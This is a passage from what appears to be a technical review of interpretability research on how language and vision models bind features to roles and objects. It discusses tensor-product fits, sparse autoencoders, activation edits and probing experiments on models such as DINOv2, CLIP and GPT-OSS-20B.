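| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990 | 97.9 | 0.991 | 99.5 | 0.985 | 99.9 |

The constructed latents match the pairs about as well as the supervised ones do, except in Qwen3-8B. The top-k latents score lower, but this doesn't prove that they are worse, because a latent for some other real property of the sentences would also score badly.

The constructed SAE reached an $R^2$ of 0.982 for OLMo-2-13B, while the formula reached only 0.64, because the SAE has an easier task. It receives the activation and can give each latent any positive strength, whereas the formula starts from three words. The construction doesn't force most latents to be zero. The latent for "chef as subject" measures how similar the subject's vector is to the vector for "chef", so it can be weakly active for other subjects too. The quality score would not reveal this weak activity,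 because it depends only on which sentences produce the stronger response. The result shows that directions for the pairs exist and can be calculated, but not that the code is sparse.

### Patches and edits

Zhang and McCoy also used the formula to predict the effects of activation patching. One of their prompts was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". The other had "actor" in place of "linguist". Ordinary patching needs a run of the model on each prompt. With the formula, one can instead calculate the second activation from the first:

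$$h_{\text{actor}} \approx h_{\text{linguist}} - W\,\mathrm{vec}\big((f_{\text{linguist}} - f_{\text{actor}})\,r_{\text{subj}}^T\big).$$

They did this at every layer and at 14 token positions, and measured how far each patch moved the model's answer. The effects of the calculated patches correlated with those of the ordinary patches at 0.9998 for OLMo-2-13B, 0.99999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.99991 for GPT-OSS-20B. The formula therefore reproduces the patches almost exactly. However, the two prompts contain different nouns and are not a swap pair, so the patch's success does not show that the model uses the pairing.

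McCoy and colleagues (2026) edited a network's activations to change the roles of words without changing the words themselves. They asked GPT-OSS-20B to rewrite sentences such as "The economists stopped the polite tourists" in the present tense. In the activations, they subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. In 98 per cent of such edits, the model answered as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 types of edit, including some to arithmetic and computer code, accuracy averaged 90 per cent.

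These edits changed the vectors at every token that should contain information about the moved word. When the researchers edited only the word's own token, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but changing a word's role worked much worse. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over several tokens, and an SAE applied to one token at a time would capture only part of it.

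### Shared parts or unrelated pairs

Both the $R^2$ values and the patches fit a simpler account. Let $a_{f,r} = W\,\mathrm{vec}(f r^T)$ be the vector that one pair contributes. Then

$$\hat{h} = b + a_{\text{chef,subj}} + a_{\text{see,verb}} + a_{\text{pilot,obj}},$$

which is a plain sum of directions, as in the linear representation hypothesis. A list of 159 unrelated vectors, one for each pair, would have the same form. "Chef as subject" would then have no more in common with "chef as object" than with "pilot as object", which is the kind of code that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to.

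A tensor formula can match any such list if its word and role vectors are long enough. In the sentence experiments, Zhang and McCoy gave each of the 82 words a vector with at least 128 entries and each of the three roles a vector with four. At those lengths, the word vectors can all be linearly independent, and so can the role vectors. If they are, their outer products are also independent, and $W$ can map each product to any vector. The high $R^2$ therefore shows that the contributions of the pairs roughly add up, but not that pairs with the same word or the same role have anything in common.

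The two accounts make different predictions about pairs that were missing when the researchers fitted the formula. If "professor" appears only as an object in the fitting data, the tensor formula can still build a vector for "professor as subject" from the vectors for "professor" and the subject role, whereas a list of unrelated pairs has no vector for it.

Zhang and McCoy tested this by excluding seven nouns from the subject position and seven others from the object position. For the three embedding models, average $R^2$ was 0.95 on the 5,145 sentences with an excluded noun-role pair, compared with 0.97 on new sentences without one. This is hard to explain if the noun-role pairs are unrelated. It is weaker evidence about binding, because a noun might contribute mostly the same vector in both roles. That shared vector would keep $R^2$ high for an excluded pair, but it could not distinguish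 two sentences that differ only in which noun is the subject and which is the object.

The experiments on digit sequences excluded one token from each position. Substitution accuracy on sequences with at least one excluded token-position pair averaged 94 per cent, ranging from 82 per cent for one copying network to 100 per cent for the simplest recurrent networks. These results may not show directly that the formula puts tokens in the right places, because a process of elimination could produce them. If five tokens have known positions, the sixth must go in the remaining one. Among randomly generated sequences with at least one excluded pair, about 88 per cent would have only one.

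The companion paper by McCoy and colleagues accounts for correct answers reached by elimination. If a formula captures which $n$ items are present but not where they belong, its best guess has a $1/n!$ chance of being right, which is 1 in 2 for two items and 1 in 120 for five. On validation examples with five missing pairs, accuracy was between 86 and 90 per cent for Gemma, Llama and OLMo models.

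These figures depended on a penalty that pushes unneeded entries of the filler and role vectors to zero. Without it, accuracy was 0 per cent in all three cases, presumably because the formula had memorised each pair separately. The penalty does not appear to create the shared structure, since the method failed to generalise on artificial codes that had no shared parts.

Results were also above the guessing rate for all seven language models, except in some of the earliest layers, and for GPT-OSS-20B on every task but arithmetic. This is the best evidence from these fits that language models combine reusable fillers with reusable roles. It does not show that the models combine them with an outer product, because the formula also covers other methods, including a separate matrix for each slot.

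### Fixed templates and chosen roles

In Zhang and McCoy's template, the subject is always the second word, so the formula would fit a network that records only word order just as well as one that records who does what to whom.

More varied sentences can distinguish roles based on word order from grammatical roles. In sentences with passives and subordinate clauses, McCoy and colleagues found that word-order roles fitted the vectors at the full stop better. Across all tokens in GPT-OSS-20B during language tasks, grammatical roles fitted best. They also took two edits that moved an adjective by the same number of words but between different grammatical positions, and tested each edit in its own sentence and in the other's. With prepositional phrases, the edits worked at least 94 per cent of the time in the right sentence and at most 7 per cent in the wrong one. With relative clauses the contrast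 was weaker, and one type of mismatched edit still worked 61 per cent of the time. The model's roles therefore largely reflect grammar, but perhaps not entirely.

The researchers also have to choose the roles in advance, and roles that fit well may include information the network doesn't represent. For example, roles that count positions from both ends can fit a network that counts only from the left. Longer sentences need more roles. To analyse two clauses joined by "and", McCoy and colleagues used six, with a separate subject, verb and object for each clause. This avoids the confusion in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of John and Bill, but only because the researchers knew how many clauses there were, which ordinary text doesn't specify.

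### Order stored as magnitude

A network can also keep track of positions without giving each one its own direction. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks to repeat up to nine tokens from a vocabulary of 30. The smallest networks gave each token the same direction wherever it appeared and used its magnitude to record its position. In a simplified version, the sequence $a, b, c$ becomes

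$$h = e_a + 0.1\,e_b + 0.01\,e_c,$$

and $b, a, c$ becomes $e_b + 0.1\,e_a + 0.01\,e_c$. The network outputs the strongest token, receives it back as input and removes it from $h$, which leaves the next token as the strongest. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

They tested this by trying to change one token without disturbing the rest. In networks with 64 units, replacing the part of the vector assigned to a position never worked, and replacing the parts assigned to pairs of neighbouring tokens worked 1 per cent of the time. Changing the token's direction at the right magnitude worked 87 per cent of the time. In networks with 1,024 units, replacing the part for a position worked every time. The magnitude edit also worked 94 per cent of the time in these larger networks, so its success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. The evidence for a magnitude code in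 the small networks is that this edit usually worked while the other two almost always failed.

Neither linear probes nor probes with hidden layers could decode the whole sequence from the 64-unit networks, but a probe that removed one token at a time did so almost perfectly. An SAE might find a direction for each token, but a label such as "token $a$" would omit the position, and a sparsity penalty might remove the most weakly represented tokens.

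Csordás and colleagues studied only one type of recurrent network and did not check whether transformers use such codes. The code also suits tasks that read items back in a fixed order, but not tasks that may need any item at any time. They do note that large language models have to fit very many features into relatively small vectors, which might favour similar compression.

Zhang and McCoy reply that tensor products can describe this kind of code. They are right, because if each role vector has a single entry, with $r_1 = 1$, $r_2 = 0.1$ and $r_3 = 0.01$, the tensor formula gives exactly the sum above. But these roles are not linearly independent, so they have no unbinding vectors. To isolate the first position, a number $u$ would have to satisfy both $1 \times u = 1$ and $0.1 \times u = 0$, which is impossible. The formula can therefore fit the activations perfectly even though the linear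 probes and SAEs constructed from it don't work.

Zhang and McCoy cite some of their own networks as examples. In one that reversed sequences, a trained probe identified the first token only 59 per cent of the time and the constructed probe 57 per cent, but substitution accuracy was 99.96 per cent. However, they did not test whether this 256-unit network stored positions as magnitudes, nor did they fit the formula to the 48- and 64-unit networks in which Csordás and colleagues found the magnitude code.

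## Probing vision models for which features share an object

A role-filler formula fits an activation only if the researcher has guessed the right kind of code, but probes don't require that guess. Huang and colleagues trained probes on vision transformers to estimate how many bits of information an activation $Z$ contains about the object code $O$, which lists the objects in a picture. They also estimated how many of those bits are not already in the feature code $F$, which lists the features.

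### From a probe's loss to bits

Their measure of binding information is the uncertainty about the objects that the activation removes:

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z).$$

The entropy $H(O)$ is the average number of bits it takes to specify the objects without the activation, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the number it still takes with it. For synthetic pictures, one can calculate $H(O)$ by counting the possible scenes. The other term has to come from a probe. If a probe gives the correct object code a probability of $q(o \mid z)$, its loss on that picture is $-\log_2 q(o \mid z)$ bits. The average loss is

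$$\mathcal{L}_O = H(O \mid Z) + D(p \parallel q),$$

where $D$ measures how far the probe's probabilities $q$ are from the true ones, $p$, and is never negative. So $H(O) - \mathcal{L}_O$ is a lower bound on the binding information.

There are too many object codes for a probe to have an output for each, so Huang and colleagues had the probe predict one object at a time and summed the losses. When a probe predicts whether the picture contains a blue circle, it also receives the correct answers for all objects earlier in the list. This is fair because $H(O)$ already accounts for the dependence between answers. Without the earlier answers, one probe's loss rose from 22.0 to 27.3 bits.

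They estimated $I(F;Z)$ in the same way, from the loss $\mathcal{L}_F$ of a probe for features, and subtracted it. The result,

$$\left[H(O) - \mathcal{L}_O\right] - \left[H(F) - \mathcal{L}_F\right],$$

is no longer a lower bound. A poor feature probe makes the second bracket too small, and binding then gets credit for information about features.

### Eighteen objects in one vector

The main experiment used DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. Each object in the pictures had one of 8 colours and one of 8 shapes, giving 64 possible objects. For each picture, Huang and colleagues chose 6 colours and 6 shapes, picked 18 of the 36 combinations so that every chosen colour and shape appeared, and placed the 18 objects at random without overlap. The test pictures used selections of colours and shapes that had not occurred in training. Specifying the objects in a test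 picture takes 39.9 bits, of which the feature code accounts for 7.0.

| Probe | Input | Bits recovered | Share of all 39.9 bits (%) | Share beyond features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Summary token | 5.7 | 14.3 | 0.8 |
| Quadratic | Summary token | 17.9 | 44.9 | 37.9 |
| Deep | Summary token | 19.4 | 48.5 | 42.4 |
| Attention | All patches | 36.8 | 92.2 | 94.1 |

The deep probe had four hidden layers and about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic one, yet it recovered only 1.5 more bits. Huang and colleagues conclude that the summary token contains less than half of the binding information and that most of what it contains is quadratic. The "less than half" estimate is based on the assumption that the deep probe found nearly all the binding information in the token.

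The 0.8 per cent for linear probes also depends on the baseline. Huang and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the 5.4 bits of information about the features that a quadratic probe recovered. A linear feature probe recovered only 2.6 bits, and subtracting those instead would leave 3.1 bits, or about 9 per cent. Linear probes still do much worse than quadratic ones, but part of the gap arises because they recover less information about the features themselves, regardless of how those features are paired.

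### Why products help

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Binding can depend on products of two entries, so a quadratic probe uses a weighted sum of those products in its score, $x^TWx + b$.

Suppose a summary vector records which half of the picture each feature is in. Let $r_L$ be 1 if there is something red on the left and 0 if not, and define $r_R$, $s_L$ and $s_R$ in the same way for red on the right and for squares. Each picture has one object on each side, and the two objects are either a red square and a blue circle or a red circle and a blue square. A linear probe for "red square" computes

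$$a\,r_L + b\,r_R + c\,s_L + d\,s_R.$$

When the red square is on the left, the score is $a + c$, and when it is on the right, $b + d$. The two pictures without a red square score $a + d$ and $b + c$. Both pairs of scores have the same total, so no choice of weights can put both pictures with a red square above both pictures without one. (Features for blue and circle don't help, because blue is always on the side where red isn't.) The quadratic score

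$$r_L s_L + r_R s_R$$

is 1 for both pictures with a red square and 0 for the other two.

The quadratic probe would also fail on a plain sum of features without locations, so its success shows that the activation contains more than such a sum. It doesn't show that the network has formed a code for "red square", because the vector in this example is still a sum of slot-specific features, and the multiplication happens only in the probe.

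Huang and colleagues looked for more structure by making probes share weights. All probes for red objects used the same matrix $U_{\text{red}}$, and all probes for squares used the same matrix $V_{\text{square}}$, so the score for a red square was the inner product of $U_{\text{red}}x$ and $V_{\text{square}}x$. With a sixth of the parameters, the loss rose by only 2.4 bits. They take this as strong evidence of a conjunctive encoding based on features. The slot example would give the same result, however, with $U_{\text{red}}x = (r_L, r_R)$ and $V_{\text{square}}x = (s_L, s_R)$. All 64 combinations also appeared in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shared weights would work for a new one. (Quadratic probes are also the best at detecting whether two patches belong to one object, which *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) relates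 to the quadratic form of self-attention.)

### Pairings or counts?

Because the feature code records only whether each feature is present, any information in an activation about how many objects have a feature, such as how many are red, counts as binding information. By a rough calculation, the numbers of objects with each colour and each shape carry about 21 of the 32.9 bits that the feature code leaves out. A network that encoded only these counts, and not which colour goes with which shape, could therefore score 64 per cent, well above the 42.4 per cent that the deep probe got from the summary token.

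The linear probe's low score suggests that the token isn't simply a sum of features weighted by their counts, because a linear probe could have used those weights. The network might still record counts less directly, and those counts could explain part of what the quadratic and deep probes found. But counts cannot explain the 31.0 bits of information beyond features that the attention probe recovered from the patches.

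In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) probed SigLIP, a model trained, like CLIP, to match images with captions. Each picture contained one target, a circle or triangle in red, yellow or purple, among 10 to 50 other objects. Some of these had the target's colour and others had its shape, but none had both a target colour and a target shape. The probe had to name the target's colour and shape. To test it, the researchers swapped the target's colour or shape with that of another object, which kept the count of each colour and shape the same, and required the probe to be right about both versions. Guessing would succeed 2.8 per cent of the time.

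A probe on the summary vector succeeded 3.2 per cent of the time, and a probe on the average of all patches succeeded 3.5 per cent of the time. Both were almost always right when the target was alone. No probe of either kind exceeded 8.7 per cent across SigLIP, CLIP and SigLIP 2.

These probes seemed to rely on counts. On ordinary test pictures, the accuracy of the probe on averaged patches rose by 28.4 percentage points when the number of other objects with the target's shape rose from one to three, and fell by 24.9 points when the number with the opposite shape rose by as much. This is a reason to interpret the 42.4 per cent more cautiously, though it doesn't prove that the probes on DINOv2 also relied on counts.

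### Reading the patches before pooling them

Huang and colleagues prove that no layer can contain more binding information than the layer before it, because a network computes each layer from the previous one. Later layers can only preserve that information, lose it or make it easier to read. Their results suggest that much of it survives in the patches but is lost in a single vector.

Their attention probe learns a query $q_k$ for each object $k$, compares it with every patch vector $s_i$, and averages the patches according to how well they match:

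$$\bar{s}_k = \sum_i a_{k,i}\,s_i, \qquad a_{k,i} = \frac{\exp(q_k^Ts_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q_k^Ts_j)}.$$

A quadratic readout of $\bar{s}_k$ then decides whether the object is present. When the object was present, the patch with the most weight was almost always on it. Since the objects don't overlap, an average weighted this way contains mainly one colour and one shape, and the readout only has to check that they are the right ones. So different objects' features are in different patches, but the result does not show that any patch encodes a combination of colour and shape.

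Michalkiewicz and colleagues' foveated probe is even simpler, because it uses the same learned query for every picture. It labelled both versions correctly 93.5 per cent of the time, against 99.3 per cent for a probe given the target's true location. Only the target has both a target colour and a target shape, so the query could find it by adding the evidence for colour and shape in each patch.

They also explain why averaging over the whole picture fails. If changing the target affects only $M$ of the $N$ patches, the average moves by

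$$\Delta\bar{x} \approx \frac{M}{N}\,\Delta x_{\text{target}},$$

where $\Delta x_{\text{target}}$ is the average change in the affected patches. The target covers no more than about 9 of SigLIP's 729 patches, so the average moves by about 1 per cent as much as the patches do. Meanwhile, every other object affects the average too. By their measure, variation due to the other objects was 7 times as large as the effect of changing the target when there were 10 to 19 of them, and 15 times as large when there were 40 or more. With the foveated probe, the ratio stayed near 0.3.

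The advantage was smaller on photographs. The questions came in pairs about two things of the same kind, such as an animal higher up in the picture and one lower down, and a probe had to name both colours correctly. The foveated probe, which formed its query from the question, did so for 17.0 per cent of pairs. Averaging the patches gave 4.3 per cent, and using the questions without the picture gave 2.3 per cent. A probe given the object's location reached 33.0 per cent. The paper's main text says this last probe pooled the original patches, but its appendix describes cropping the object out and enlarging it before encoding. If the appendix is right, the 33.0 per cent doesn't show how much information the original patches contained.

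### Linear probes with fewer objects

Linear probes do much better when there are only two objects. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained a linear probe for each shape to predict that shape's colour from CLIP's image vector. On new scenes with two objects, the probes were right 96 per cent of the time. There were eight possible colours, but guessing between the two in the picture would already be right about half the time. As a control, the researchers trained a network only to recognise which attributes were present, and linear probes on its image vectors reached 66 per cent. With more objects, accuracy for CLIP fell to around 60 per cent.

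Uselis and colleagues offer an explanation for the success with two objects. A sum of one vector per object, which fits CLIP's caption vectors well, also fits the image vectors of CLIP and DINOv2. They estimated each object's vector by averaging over the scenes that contain it. When they subtracted both object vectors from CLIP's image vectors and trained new probes on the remainder, accuracy at identifying objects fell from 96 to 1 per cent. Subtracting vectors for the separate features instead lowered accuracy only to 85 per cent, although the features themselves became almost impossible to decode. A sum of object vectors, unlike a sum of feature vectors, preserves which features belong together, and a linear probe can read this pairing as long as the objects' directions are different enough.

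Crowding may make it hard for linear probes to tell 18 objects apart. Vectors for single features account for much of each object's vector, so the vectors for a red square and a red circle are similar, and a probe has to detect the small difference between them with 17 other objects present. But crowding alone would not explain why products help so much, and these experiments don't show how much of the linear probes' failure it causes.

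The object vectors don't seem to follow a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained some encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes and found that those that generalised to new combinations were well described by a formula that multiplies feature vectors. When they fitted the same formula to CLIP and DINOv2, it predicted which features a new combination would show but almost never which objects. This is also evidence against interpreting the quadratic probe's shared weights as a sign that DINOv2 multiplies colour by shape.

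### What this suggests for sparse autoencoders

None of these studies trained a sparse autoencoder, so the following claims about sparse autoencoders are inferences. Because a standard encoder is linear up to its last step, a single latent can separate scenes with a red square from scenes without one only if a linear probe could too. Latents for whole objects are possible where a scene vector is a sum of object vectors, as in CLIP with two objects. A "red square" latent would probably be unreliable in the summary token of an 18-object picture, because linear probes recovered little there even when they were trained with labels and given the answers for other objects.

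Information about which features share an object could still be spread over several latents, such as "red on the left" and "square on the left". A researcher could recover it by multiplying the latents' activations, but would miss it by labelling the latents one by one. Training a dictionary on single patches avoids much of this problem, but the researcher then has to track which latents are active in the same patch.

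### Occlusion, more features and photographs

In further experiments, Huang and colleagues joined the summary token to the average of the patches and measured the share of binding information beyond features. They first varied occlusion by raising or lowering the camera above three-dimensional shapes. DINOv2-Large's share fell from 58.7 per cent in the highest view, where objects hid each other least, to 45.0 per cent in the lowest.

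CLIP's share also fell, to 47.7 per cent, as the numbers of colours and shapes each grew from one to seven, though it fell far more slowly than the number of possible pairings grew. Pictures with more colours and shapes could also contain more objects, up to half the number of possible combinations, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more colours and shapes from the effect of more objects.

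For photographs, Huang and colleagues took the 20 most common kinds of object in Visual Genome, a collection of images with detailed labels, and paired them with colours or other attributes. DINOv2-Large and two versions of CLIP recovered between 39.9 and 47.0 per cent, not far from the 41.8 to 56.4 per cent for coloured shapes. The figures for photographs depend on an estimate of the initial uncertainty, because nobody can count the possible photographs. The estimate assumes that objects occur independently. Real objects tend to occur together, so it probably overstates the uncertainty and inflates the models' scores.

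### Measuring binding from geometry

A different approach is to compare the regions of activation space that features occupy. In a 2025 workshop paper, Huang, Li and colleagues, in *The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, propose a binding score based on the principal angles between the subspaces of different concepts, and check it with probes. They also built pairs of images with the same features bound differently. The smallest principal angle between subspaces $A$ and $B$ is given by

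$$\cos\theta_1 = \max_{a \in A,\; b \in B} a^Tb,$$

where $a$ and $b$ have length 1. The remaining angles come from repeating this in directions perpendicular to those already found.

Principal angles between the subspaces of single features can miss a pairing. In the slot example, "red" has two directions, one for each side, and "square" has two others. If all four are perpendicular, every principal angle between the red and square subspaces is 90 degrees. The angle is also 90 degrees in a plain sum with one direction for red and a perpendicular one for square, although only the slots preserve the pairing.

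Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, tested other geometric measures on 26 vision models. Each model had to match a picture to another with the same shapes in the same positions but in different colours, using only the similarity between the pictures' vectors. The correlation with accuracy was between 0.02 and 0.11 for three measures of how evenly a model's vectors spread out, and 0.69 for a measure of how many independent directions the vector moves in when the picture changes slightly. Chung and Kim did not test the principal-angle score.

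On this task DINOv2-Large scored 23.8 per cent and CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 13.0 per cent, whereas Huang and colleagues' probes recovered slightly more binding information from that CLIP model than from DINOv2-Large on coloured shapes. The tasks differ, since the first pairs shapes with positions and the second pairs them with colours. A trained probe can also pick out directions that hardly affect the overall similarity between two vectors. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure what can be decoded from an activation, which the model itself may be unable to use.

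## Evidence on parts and wholes in vision models

Colour and shape are properties of one object, but a car's wheel is an object itself, and it has to be in the right place. An early account of how a network checks this comes from *Zoom In* by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who studied InceptionV1, an image classifier built from convolutions. A convolutional network computes each neuron at every position in the picture, using the same weights each time and only a small window of the layer below. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars. Leaving out some intermediate steps, its activation at position $p$ is

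$$a_{\text{car}}(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_f \sum_{\delta} w_f(\delta)\,a_f(p+\delta)\Big),$$

where $f$ runs over the features of the layer below and $\delta$ over the positions in the window. Each feature therefore has a small grid of weights. For this neuron, windows count in favour of a car at the top of the grid, and wheels at the bottom.

Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are 1 for a window above or a wheel below and −1 for a window below or a wheel above, with $b = 0$. An ordinary car scores 2. A jumbled car with its wheels above its windows scores −2, which becomes 0. The two pictures, much like a swap pair, contain the same parts, and the neuron distinguishes them. But the rule that windows go above wheels is in the weights, so a list of the active features in both layers would include "wheel", "window" and "car" but not the rule.

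The neuron adds up the evidence without recording which car each part came from. If one car stands partly in front of another, the rear car's windows may be directly above the front car's wheels, and the score is again 2. In the next layer, the network spreads its car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues explain that this works as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

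"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes a circuit that processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways, although the network could have detected eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. The evidence for this circuit comes mainly from reading its weights, and the researchers left testing it by editing those weights to later work.

### Do two patches belong to the same object?

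Attention in a vision transformer can link any two patches, however far apart, so one can test whether the network represents a pair of patches as belonging to the same object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to test this on photographs from ADE20K, a dataset with labelled object outlines.

The linear probe scores each patch and adds the scores, $Wx + Wy + b$. The quadratic probe multiplies the two patches' vectors, $x^TWy + b$, and a restricted version multiplies only their matching entries. Two other probes classify each patch separately, one by kind of object and the other by individual object, and then compare the results.

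The linear probe cannot work in general because, with two patches from each of two zebras, the two correct pairs have the same total score as two wrong pairs made from the same four patches, whatever $W$ is. A linear probe cannot find a red square in a vector with slots for much the same reason. The quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onward. It also did better than its restricted version, which suggests that the information is spread over many dimensions.

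| Model | Training | Best accuracy (%) | Depth of best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | Matching different crops of an image | 86.7 | 100 |
| DINOv2-Base | Same | 87.5 | 82 |
| DINOv2-Large | Same | 90.2 | 78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | Same | 88.8 | 77 |
| ViT-Large | Labelled images | 84.2 | 39 |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 82.9 | 65 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3 | 13 |

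Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time. A simple threshold on the distance between the two patches' vectors reached 77.2 per cent. MAE hardly improves on these baselines. Li and colleagues conclude that networks acquire binding through particular kinds of training.

In one picture, the probe for DINOv2-Large separated overlapping deer and joined two disconnected regions of the same deer. InceptionV1's car neuron could not do this. Another picture showed two identical red cars, a red car of a different make and a red boat. In the early layers, the probe gave high scores to patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers it distinguished the cars, and in the late layers it increasingly treated them all as one object.

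Li and colleagues prove that if two identical patches also had the same position code, attention would give both the same output. Whatever distinguishes identical cars must therefore come from their positions. Position could also explain another of their results. With four identical cars, they subtracted the vectors of one car from the corresponding vectors of the other three, and the differences formed three separate clusters. These clusters would appear if each car had its own tag, like a binding ID, but also if the network simply encoded position linearly, because each copy is shifted by a constant amount.

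To test whether the signal matters, the researchers took the part of each patch's vector that the probe uses at layer 18 of 24 and shuffled it among the patches of each picture. They then trained new linear classifiers to outline individual objects. The overlap with the true outlines fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent, and DINOv2's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead gave every patch of an object the average of that part across the object, the overlap rose to 37.0 per cent.

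These directions clearly carry useful information, but that information may include position or object type, so the damage may not come from lost binding. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance.

### Nearness and category

Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answers for such pairs depend on the distance $d$ between the patches. The probability of "same object" followed

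$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

For DINOv3 on COCO, another collection of labelled photographs, the probe's performance fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 beyond 15 patches. The floor $c$ was about 0.43, and $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches, the distance over which the first term shrinks by almost two-thirds. On ADE20K, the curves for objects of different sizes nearly coincided, so the probe did worse on large objects mainly because their patches are farther apart. The decline also appeared with three kinds of probe and in CLIP. In MAE, the signal was too weak to measure a decline.

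The floor alone does not show that distant patches stay bound. Singal trained the probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a probe with no information would output 0.5 for every pair. To test whether distant patches stay bound, one would need to compare the floor with the probes' outputs for patches of different objects at the same distance.

Singal links the floor to object class. The probes were about 13 percentage points less accurate at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. This gap remained after matching for distance or size, and it was about twice the gap for a simple threshold on similarity. Across the four layers tested in each model, the floor and the gap tended to rise and fall together, though four points are too few to establish a connection.

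The two studies differ on where in the network grouping by class occurs. Singal found the largest gap in DINOv2 halfway through the network and the smallest at the last layer, whereas Li and colleagues saw the red cars merge in the late layers. Singal's result is the better guide to ordinary scenes because it covers many photographs, while Li and colleagues used a few constructed pictures.

Singal also paired a patch on a part, such as a handle, with a patch on the mug it belongs to. The probe grouped these pairs as often as it grouped two patches of the whole mug. This shows that parts are grouped with their objects, but not that the network represents them as parts. The probe gives the same answer whichever patch comes first, so it can't show which patch is part of the other.

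### Evidence for individual objects

On Singal's reading, "object binding" in these models is local coherence plus category. One way to test this is to remove category and appearance as cues. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained quadratic probes on pictures of two identical blobs, then tested them on whole blobs and on blobs scrambled by rotating patches or swapping them within a blob. Accuracy was usually higher for whole blobs, so a continuous outline helps, though some of the difference may arise because the probes never saw scrambled blobs in training. Accuracy for scrambled blobs was still far above chance, so much of the signal must come from other cues, such as proximity.

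Tartaglini and Lepori also found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that link neighbouring patches more strongly when an outline runs smoothly between them. Disabling the five most sensitive heads often lowered accuracy more for whole blobs than for scrambled ones. A smooth join between neighbours is a local cue, though a chain of such joins could connect distant patches.

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) controls for category and distance together. It compares pairs of patches from one object with pairs from two objects of the same category, such as two zebras, and balances the two kinds of pair for distance and direction. It scores these comparisons with the measure Zhou used for latents, so chance is 0.5. Proximity alone scored 0.79 without the balancing and fell to chance with it. With balancing, the similarity of the patches' vectors scored only 0.55 to 0.63 in eight vision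 transformers.

Attention heads contained a clearer signal. A head computes a query and a key for each patch, and each patch receives most information from the patches whose keys best match its query. In the best head of each model, comparisons based on queries, keys or attention reached 0.62 to 0.81. The researchers chose these heads using labelled images and tested them on other images, without training a probe. MAE was among the eight models, so it seems to contain some information about individual objects that Li and colleagues' probe hardly detected.

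Patches of one object tend to read from the same region. *Objects as Addresses* summarises where patch $i$ reads by its average destination,

$$\mu_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the position of patch $j$ and $A_{ij}$ the share of attention it receives. In one head of DINOv2, this address distinguished two different body parts of one person from the same two parts of different people with a score of 0.935. If each patch simply read from its own surroundings, the difference between two addresses would equal the offset between the patches. The balancing makes those offsets equal for both kinds of pair, so the score would have been 0.5.

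Identical copies of a zebra also had separate addresses, and when the researchers moved one copy, its address moved with it. They could redirect the head towards another object by editing the part of the query that selects a region.

Nearness and category may therefore explain much of the original probe's 90 per cent accuracy, but these networks also track individual objects to some extent. The addresses resemble the pointers that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, so an SAE might represent them with latents such as "reads from the upper left". A researcher would have to compare these latents across patches.

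### Kinds and parts in dictionaries

The training loss of a standard SAE doesn't favor latents that cover whole objects. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that the loss is a sum over separate patches, so shuffling an image's patch vectors doesn't change it. In practice, SAEs often split one object or region among several latents.

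Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, penalises differences between neighbouring patches in some latents and reserves others for local detail. They tested it on DINOv2 by comparing the F1 score of the best latent for each object class with that of a linear probe. With top-k SAEs, the method raised the latents' score from 57.5 to 65.4 per cent of the probe's, but made reconstruction worse. The latents cover regions more completely, but the penalty would also favour a single "zebra" region for two zebras side by side.

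Other designs arrange latents in a hierarchy, which can mean that one thing is a kind of another, as a dog is a kind of animal, or that it is part of another, as a paw is part of a dog. Only the part-whole relation involves binding, because a paw and a dog are different individuals, and in a picture of two dogs a network has to represent which paws belong to which dog. The other relation needs no such matching, since every dog is an animal and the dog and the animal are the same individual.

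Tree SAE, from Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, assigns each latent a parent and allows it to be active only when the parent is:

$$z_i^* = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_{\text{parent}(i)}^* > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Latents at the top of the tree have no such restriction. Cao and colleagues show that this condition is not enough to establish a meaningful relation. In one dictionary, a latent for times, such as "weekdays" and "morning", was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was, so the political latent counted as its child. They therefore also require both latents' directions to point towards the child's concept. If $d_c^*$ is that concept's direction, estimated with a probe, and $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the directions of the child and parent latents, the score is

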